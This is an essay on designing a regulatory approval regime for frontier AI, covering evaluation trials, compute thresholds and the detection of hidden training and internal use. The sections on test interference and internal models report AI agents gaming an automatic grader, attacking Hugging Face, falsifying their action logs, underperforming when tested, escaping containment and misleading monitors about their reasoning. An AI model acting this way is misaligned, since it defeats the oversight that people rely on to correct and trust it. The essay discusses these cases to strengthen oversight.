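The best way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to watch them use it on a safe substitute task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet, then compared how many in each group completed a core set of biology tasks.

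The AI group did no better, with 5.2 percent completing the core tasks against 6.6 percent of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

These results are a useful check on written tests, in which leading models have outperformed experts at developing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Someone who looked only at those scores would probably have expected the models to help novices much more than they did. A novice has to ask the right questions, recognize a bad answer and carry out the work by hand.

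The trial also resembles a clinical trial in its safeguards against bias. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

The trial would still not have been enough to approve Heron, which may raise novices' success by no more than 5 points. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the trial's main result runs from about a 9-point decrease to a 6-point increase. The best estimate is that AI made no useful difference, but the trial was slightly too small to rule out an increase of more than 5 points.

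The time a trial takes is a bigger problem than its size. The participants worked with models from mid-2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released much more capable ones. A regulator can't run a new trial for every model without delaying each release by months. It could instead use occasional trials to calibrate cheaper tests, by having novices use a model in a laboratory and testing the same model with written questions. If a later model scored much higher on the written questions, the regulator would know that the old trial no longer covered it.

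### When the model interferes with the test

In the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, investigators found that 11 million diesel vehicles contained software that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Salvador uses the case to warn about companies that cheat. An AI model that recognizes a test could also behave differently during testing than in normal use, even if no one at the company intended it. Salvador also cites experiments in which helpful chatbots deceived their evaluators.

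Reading a model's reasoning gives testers some protection against the model underperforming on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was unlikely to be doing this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the review, which also found many cases of cheating. Such reviews can miss problems because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

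The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much worse case of interference. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. The benchmark's designers had included these tasks by mistake, since it is hard to tell whether an attacker can use a given software flaw. The agents used their message board to look for a general way to fool the automatic grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

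The agents also believed that the grader would read the records of their actions, so they developed ways to falsify those records. OpenAI's test didn't include this check. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined. The falsifications it found were all small experiments, but it couldn't rule out having missed more extensive ones.

This is a problem for any regulator that plans to rely on test records. An examiner would need records that the model can't alter, kept on machines it can't reach. The company would also have to show that its test tasks can be completed, because an agent may behave differently when they can't. The July results are still relevant, since agents will sometimes be given impossible tasks in ordinary use too.

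Testing can do harm before any decision on release. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A regulator would therefore have to approve the arrangements for the riskiest tests before they start. The regime would also have to cover models that companies don't plan to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that did most to drive the attack as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release, so a regime limited to public deployment would not have covered it.

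METR's investigation gives some idea of what an examiner's work would involve. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. AI agents did much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free, but the researchers described the agents as often unreliable. The researchers couldn't run their own experiments on the main model. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set.

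METR stands by its conclusions, but it also says it was aware throughout that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

### Ways to make test results more trustworthy

Salvador wants the regulator to have full access to the model, which would let testers try fine-tuning it or building software around it. He thinks they should use whatever methods will be available to the model's users. If Heron's customers will be able to fine-tune the model, for example, testing only the original version gives little evidence of how safe the release would be.

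Evaluators also benefit from access to what the company knows. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence and could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers of such a report have to take its reasoning partly on trust. A regulator could examine all the evidence itself while keeping the same material confidential.

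If a company trains a model on the questions in a public test, even accidentally, the score partly measures memory. The regulator can check for this by writing private questions of the same difficulty and comparing the results. A model that scores 90 percent on the public version and 60 percent on the private one has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones. A company that runs the private test on its own servers can record the questions, so the regulator should use isolated machines where it can and retire questions after a few reviews. Some outside experts would still have to check the questions, since even the published benchmark in the OpenAI incident contained impossible tasks.

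When the regulator repeats a secret sample of the company's experiments, its chance of catching fraud depends on the size of the sample. If the company reports 60 experiments and has falsified 6, a regulator that repeats 10 at random has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 92 percent. If only one result were false, the regulator would miss it about five times out of six with a sample of 10, so it should always repeat the few experiments that matter most and choose the rest at random.

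A regulator that repeats a company's evaluation won't get exactly the same result, even if the company reported honestly. If a model succeeds half the time and each of them makes 200 attempts, their results can differ by nearly 10 percentage points through chance alone. The certification plan should state in advance how large a difference needs an explanation. Repeating a badly designed test doesn't fix it, because the regulator would get the same misleading answer as the company.

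A company could also mislead the regulator without falsifying anything. Drug trials are hard to hide, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but a company can secretly test an AI model on its own computers. If a noncompliant model has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, a company that runs the test 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one pass to report. The remedy is to make the company register each test before running it and report every attempt.

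Each test report should give the exact version of the model, the software and tools around it, the computing power it could use and the number of attempts. It should also explain how the graders judged success, what they excluded, and how uncertain the result is. Companies could follow such a standard now, without a new law, and outsiders could then find mistakes like those METR and others found in the time horizon estimates.

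### Forecasts during training

Heron's developer had to make checkpoint forecasts before training. Such forecasts can show whether a company understands how its model is developing. To check them, the company could run small tests very often, larger ones less often, and the full set on a regular schedule.

Developers can base these forecasts on scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to how well the model predicts text. They then have to convert that measure into scores on tasks such as finding software flaws. This second step is less reliable because some abilities appear suddenly.

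A company can make almost any forecast come true by giving it a very wide margin of error. Salvador would accept wide margins for novel models as long as the company narrows them during training. Setting security requirements by the top of the forecast range would also help, because a company with a wider range would then face stricter requirements. If results still repeatedly fall outside the company's forecasts, the regulator has reason to doubt the rest of its safety argument.

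Forecasts also need a stable measure. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it is hard to say whether she was right in January or in March. A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping the same tasks throughout a training run, even if it also adds harder ones.

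### Starting with the risks that tests can detect

Researchers have partly followed Salvador's advice to improve evaluations. Since 2024, hands-on biology studies have grown from ten participants to 153 in one trial, and outside investigators have examined confidential evidence at two leading companies. Statisticians and volunteers are checking the best-known measure of AI ability. Salvador also advised regulators to start collecting private tests, and the classified hacking test called for in the June 2026 executive order could be a start.

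Most of this work has gone into finding out what models can do, and much less into measuring how often the tests are wrong, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Models have also improved so quickly that testers have had to spend much of their effort replacing tests that became too easy.

An approval regime could still begin with a few risks if it treated evidence that a model has a dangerous ability as stronger than evidence that it lacks one. Testers who get a model to carry out a dangerous hacking task know that it can, but if they fail, either the model lacks the ability or they didn't find the right method. An initial approval rule could therefore require any model that shows a dangerous ability to have safeguards that withstand skilled outsiders' attempts to get around them. A model that doesn't show the ability could be approved for a limited time and retested as methods improve.

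Hacking is probably the best place to start. Testers can check most results automatically and repeat the tests within days, so the regulator would soon have data on its own error rates. Biological weapons could come next, with written tests calibrated against occasional laboratory trials. The regulator would have to accept more uncertainty there, because a realistic trial takes months and nobody can safely test the final steps.

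Misalignment is the hardest to include, since a model that recognizes a test may hide the behavior testers are looking for. The regulator could refuse models that deceive users or exceed their instructions in tests, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it shouldn't treat a good result as proof that a model is trustworthy. For powerful agents, it could ask the company to show that its monitoring and containment would work even if the model tried to defeat them.

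The main objection to a partial gate is that people may take approval to mean that a model is safe in general. Companies would also have a reason to concentrate on the dangers that are tested and neglect the rest. The approval document could reduce the first problem by listing the dangers the regulator did not assess. The second is harder to avoid, which is a good reason to add new tests as soon as they are reliable enough. But waiting until tests exist for every danger would leave companies free to release models that have failed existing tests.

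## Which models should have to apply?

Under Salvador's design, a company needs permission before it starts training a model, so it has to know at the planning stage whether the rules cover that model. It can't run a hacking test at that stage, because the model doesn't exist yet. The regulator can't examine every model either, since developers publish huge numbers of them and most do modest jobs such as transcribing speech. The regulator therefore needs a rule for deciding which models must go through approval, based on facts a company has before training.

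Salvador chose training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company can estimate this in advance with a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six are for making a prediction, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this rule.

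The regulator can check the declared figure against the number of chips and how long they are booked. Suppose Heron's developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The 3 × 10²⁶ operations it declared would take 87 days. If it has booked the chips for a year, the regulator should ask what it plans to do with the remaining time.

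Compute is also a rough guide to cost. At $2 an hour for each of those chips, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. The threshold therefore exempts universities and most small companies without a separate rule.

### How a compute threshold decays

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, but the amount needed to reach a given ability falls each year as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

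Language models have improved faster. *Certified Safe* used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies each rate to an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations.

| Estimate | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until a tenth is enough |
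|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 53 months |
| *Certified Safe* | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |

At Ho's rate, a run that cost $140 million would cost about $4 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. If a legislature lowered its threshold tenfold, the same problem would return after only 15 months.

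These figures probably overstate what a small developer can do. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders get the savings later.

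### Why the regulator wants to move it both ways

Salvador reports that the computing used to train frontier models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If that continued for two years, a regulator that wanted to examine only the few leading models would have to raise its threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 1.6 × 10²⁷. A regulator that wanted to keep covering every model as capable as the original 10²⁶ ones would have to lower it to 2.8 × 10²⁴, almost 600 times below the other regulator's threshold.

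The right threshold depends on the danger. Unforeseen abilities will probably appear first in the most advanced models, so a threshold meant to catch them should move with the frontier. A fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, becomes cheaper to develop every year, so the threshold for it has to fall.

The first model with a dangerous ability is a better starting point for lowering the threshold than the 2024 figure, because people have used models of roughly the 2024 standard for some time without a catastrophe. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in the main operating systems and browsers, according to the Chinese technology site 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026). If a model like that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026, someone might match it for about $4 million in 2028, and could release their version without Anthropic's safeguards.

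### The models that a 2024 threshold would have missed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that many used considerably fewer, and that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that the count includes training after pretraining.

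A threshold set at Salvador's figure would therefore have exempted most of the year's new Claude models from applying, though it might still have covered the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement allows for the Mythos and Fable models being above 10²⁶, and guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. Other companies mostly keep their figures secret.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOPs since June. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That is weaker evidence, because the models involved were OpenAI's and he acknowledges that Anthropic can't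 see other developers' training data.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, which could help the richest companies. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first point, at least for Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models were less than ten times above 10²⁵, if above it at all. The second point is stronger, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million at the chip prices used above, which many startups can afford. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had warned in October that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He would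 probably be right if compute were the only test.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk," and so falls under the strictest rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

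California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), says Illinois has a similar law. It also warns that California's early choices about which companies to cover will shape its management of AI risk for years.

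California made its threshold hard to change. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure by regulation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. Lawmakers removed that power, dropped coverage of some models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue figure from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the legislature can now change the definition. The California Department of Technology has to recommend updates, but it stopped taking public comments on June 1, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

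California may soon go further. In November, the governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Basic duties would then need no threshold, but an approval regime would still need one.

The federal definition in the June executive order gives no compute figure and relies on the classified hacking test instead. The framework is also unpublished, so a developer can't tell from public documents whether its next model will qualify.

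### Testing the model instead

Some rules could depend on ability directly, as do the companies' own safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes.

Using this as a filter is circular, because the regulator would have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. An inexpensive screening test would help. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule could require a full review of every model above a certain score. The company could screen checkpoints during training and stop for permission if one crossed the limit, but this would come too late to decide whether training should begin. A general score can also miss a model that is capable in only one field. The 2023 executive order addressed that problem by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

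The regulator could instead use a forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict how well AI agents will do on benchmarks. Some start from compute and others from the release date, which helps because later models benefit from better algorithms.

A threshold could also fall on a fixed schedule. To match Ho's rate, it would have to drop about 14 percent a month. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10²³ operations, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A run of that size would cost roughly $640,000. Hardly any regulator could review every model above that threshold.

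Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Developers can forecast it before a large training run. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on them. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and learns from the results. Two companies also can't compare their figures unless they test their models on the same text.

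### Regulating the company instead

A rule can also apply to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue or research spending. These figures don't change when someone invents a better algorithm, and accountants can check them. Such a rule can cover small models and models used only in-house, which a compute threshold may miss.

Revenue alone is a poor test of which developers should have to apply. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General, therefore lists research spending, money raised, market value and staff numbers as well as revenue.

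Research spending seems the best of these, because it measures the activity that produces frontier models. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would impose limits on developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. Requiring both conditions, rather than either one, answers much of Sacks's objection, because it would exempt a startup that spent $14 million on a training run. It would also exempt a bank with a large research budget but no large model.

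Leading companies easily pass the spending test. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if only a fifth of that went to research, its research spending passed $1 billion in three months. In all of 2023, however, it spent $433 million on computing, so the same test would probably have missed it while it was developing its early models.

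The main gap in this approach is that it can miss a dangerous model from a small company. DeepSeek's V3 was below even the EU's compute threshold. SB 53's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Officials could fill this gap by designating individual models, but only if they know the models exist. The power to designate would need published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal, all of which were missing in June.

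### Three models from 2026

The table applies these filters to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and the internal OpenAI prototype that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack. The compute entries are guesses, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures for these models. The company rule is SB 27's definition, used here to decide who must apply for approval.

| Filter | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI prototype |
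|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Probably exempt | Possibly covered | Unknown |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Probably covered | Very probably covered | Probably covered |
| Company's research spending and one model above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Test of hacking ability | Unclear | Very probably covered | Probably covered, if tested in time |
| Designation under the EU's rules | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, as OpenAI never put it on the market |

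The company rule does best here partly because all three models come from very large developers. It also covers too many models. Anthropic and OpenAI train many small models that pose no serious danger, and putting each of them through full approval would waste time.

Tiers would reduce that waste. A covered company could send a short notice for every substantial new model, including internal ones, with its compute, intended use and screening results. The regulator would then require a full application only for models that were more capable than any it had already approved, or that showed a dangerous ability. Smaller companies with a model above 10²⁵ operations could file the same notice. If a notice cost $10,000 and a full application $10 million, a thousand notices would cost as much as one application, so the regulator could set the notice threshold low. But Kinniment and colleagues find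 that abilities are increasingly hard to measure, so a low screening score shouldn't be enough to exempt a company's most advanced model from a full application.

The notice would also have to cover models trained to imitate larger ones. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model may inherit a dangerous ability, but its own training is below every general threshold in the table.

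### Should the filter be an urgent step?

Salvador left the search for a better filter until the first approvals, assuming that a compute threshold would work in the meantime. That is now doubtful, because only 14 months after SB 53 was signed, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's new models were below the law's threshold. The filter also determines how many applications the regulator will receive, and therefore how many examiners it needs. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill still uses 10²⁶, so a mistake in the first draft could easily end up in law.

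There is a reasonable case for waiting. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most are well known, so a regulator could start with a list of names. Kaplan's figures come from one unusually efficient developer, whose strongest models may still exceed 10²⁶. Changing a threshold is much quicker than building a reliable test for biological weapons. If researchers spent the next year looking for an ideal filter, they might take time away from that test, and better algorithms could make the filter obsolete before the regime began.

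That case is convincing about the research but not about the statute. Drafters can write a company rule and a notice requirement in weeks, using definitions from existing bills. They should also let the agency change the compute figure after public notice and comment, within limits set by Congress. If they leave this until the first approvals, Congress might have to pass another law just to change the number, and companies could meanwhile release models that the old number doesn't cover.

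## How would a regulator learn of training or use it was not told about?

A company could get around the approval process by training a covered model without telling the regulator, or by training with permission and then using or selling the model before it was approved. A frontier training run keeps a large building full of chips busy for weeks, and utilities, landlords and cloud providers all see part of it. Unapproved use is harder to detect because the company already has the finished model as a file, and its engineers can start running it on a few machines the same day without anyone outside noticing.

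### Finding a training run

For a short time the US government had a rule that would have helped it look for such runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI to report that it existed, where it was and how powerful it was. Heron's developer rented a cluster of exactly that size, with 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The length of a run on it is a matter of division, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

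days = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second × share of full speed × 86,400)

At full speed, the cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of full speed the cluster would take 29 days. The table also gives times for smaller clusters at 40 percent of full speed.

| Operations per second | Chips | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
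|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 8 years | 289 days |

A company that wanted to hide a training run could use half as many chips, stay below the reporting level and finish in two months. The reporting level therefore has to be low enough that any cluster below it would take too long to be practical. If lawmakers adopted the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic recommends, a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a covered run in 29 days, so the reporting level would have to fall tenfold as well.

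Reports of this kind work best against an unknown developer. A regulator that found an unreported site with 100,000 chips would know to ask what it was for. The reports are less useful for companies that own several such sites. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026. To notice it, a regulator would need a project-by-project account of what the chips were doing, and auditors who could compare that account with scheduling records and electricity use. *Certified Safe* grades hidden training as "shallow", which therefore seems right for unknown developers but optimistic for the few companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

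The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 concerns models with hacking abilities and doesn't restore the duty. A new order could restore it quickly, because officials have already drafted the definitions, but the next president could revoke that order too. A duty written into statute would take longer to pass but would be much harder to remove.

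Many developers rent their chips, and a cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Banks have to establish who their customers are to make money laundering harder. Salvador would give cloud providers a similar duty, and would have the regulator license customers who train near the threshold. This is meant to stop a developer from splitting a run evenly between two providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither provider would know the total, so both have to report to the same agency. They also have to name whoever controls the customer, because a developer could rent through two shell companies.

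The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The department hadn't finalized the rule when Biden left office. Even a broad version wouldn't cover a company that trains in its own data centers, so the regulator needs to inspect those data centers.

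Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes a chip-smuggling bill for allowing "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason. Although nobody can move 100,000 chips overnight, a company could pause a run or delete its records within minutes.

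Surprise visits alone aren't enough either, because an inspector who visits on one random day each quarter has slightly less than a one in three chance of arriving during a 29-day training run. Inspectors should therefore spend most of each visit checking records of past work, which the company must not be able to edit.

### What chips could report

Engineers could make records harder to falsify by building the reporting into the chips. A chip could report its location or what it is computing, though reporting location is much easier.

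In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back over fiber within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy. Checks from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

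CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, examined such checks as a way to catch smugglers. It found that a central ping-based system, backed by physical inspections, would be the most robust option, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." The system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But the report also found significant shortcomings that it says policymakers have neglected. It recommends letting companies try different methods first and having an independent body run the servers.

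In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill that Rehman criticizes, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. His account is one supporter's memory of a conversation, though it fits CSET's finding that the checks are feasible.

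That bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's amendments to the annual defense bill would include the act.

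On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members want those measures in the defense bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

The act would help an approval regulator only indirectly. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't cover a cluster in Texas. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could also choose methods other than pings. An earlier version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists site audits and certificates from American companies as alternatives. Even if the regulator knew where a chip was, it wouldn't know whether the chip was training Heron or answering customers' questions.

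For a chip to reveal undisclosed training, it would have to report its workload. It could keep a signed count of its operations and a list of the other chips it exchanged data with, so that an auditor could add up a whole training run. Salvador also mentions chips that need an operating license tied to the regulator's permission to train. Without a license, a large cluster could not run at full scale. Such features have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of money, which is much harder than sending back a ping.

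Hardware takes longest because a workload record that an owner can't falsify probably needs new circuits, whereas location checks can run as software or firmware on some chips already in use. Suppose engineers start now and take 24 months to design and test the circuits, and manufacturers and data centers take another 12 to produce and install the chips. If the first approvals are 24 months away, the chips will be in place 12 months too late. If attackers then found a flaw in the circuits, a repair might have to wait for the next generation of chips.

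Old chips would also keep working. If the world's data centers held 5 million AI chips and 98 percent of them had the new feature, the remaining 100,000 could still reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Work on the hardware should start now because nobody can speed it up later, but the first approvals will have to rely instead on reports, customer checks and inspections, which the government could set up within months once it had the legal power.

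### Models that never leave the company

A company could publicly sell an unapproved model under the name of an approved one, perhaps the approved model with some safety training removed so that it performs better. The regulator can look for this by sending identical prompts to the public service and to its own copy of the approved model. Because model outputs vary from one attempt to the next, the regulator would need many prompts and a statistical comparison, and a subtle change might still go undetected. Salvador also discusses giving each model an identifying code, as the FDA requires for medical devices, but it is unclear whether codes would stop a company determined to cheat.

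Internal use is much harder to see, because there are no customers to complain and no public service to test. It also takes little computing. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so if Heron uses 200 billion parameters at a time, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. A thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second each would need 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even at a tenth of full speed, 200 chips could supply that. Those chips would make up 0.2 percent of the cluster that trained the model, and their work would look like ordinary research.

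Developers also have more to hide than they did in 2024. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

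Her sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't measure the gap they describe, but public events also suggest that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician working with an unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The model that played the largest part in the attack on Hugging Face was also internal.

### A gate before internal use

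If a developer needs the regulator's approval only for public release, that approval comes too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Before release, a model can escape from a test environment, help its developer build a more dangerous successor or sabotage the company's security, and a thief can copy it.

Requiring approval only before public release could also make secrecy more attractive. If approval takes six months, the company has the model to itself for that time, which gives its engineers an advantage over rivals who can use only approved models. If the model is valuable enough in-house, the company may never apply. According to Mills, one idea under discussion is for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products built with them. The approval law would then not cover the most capable models in the country.

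The main objection to requiring approval earlier is that companies have to run a model to test it. Training produces hundreds of checkpoints, and engineers try many of them for an hour and move on. If each trial needed a permit, safety research would slow down along with everything else. "Internal use" is also hard to define, since one engineer's test can become a tool for the whole team without anyone deciding that it should.

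A workable rule would depend on what the model can reach. A small team could study a new model in a sealed environment after sending the regulator a short notice. Before the company gave the model to other staff, or let it change the company's code or connect to the internet, the regulator would have to approve the containment and monitoring. The company could agree on those terms when it applied for permission to train, so it wouldn't have to wait once the model was ready. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which sums up the case for such a rule.

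California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write these themselves. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see more. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators embedded access, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match it. On September 29 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits participants to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

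These promises are useful practice for an approval regime, but they are voluntary, and an evaluator sees only the projects the company discloses. The regulator depends on someone working on a concealed project to report it.

### What the Volkswagen case shows about insiders

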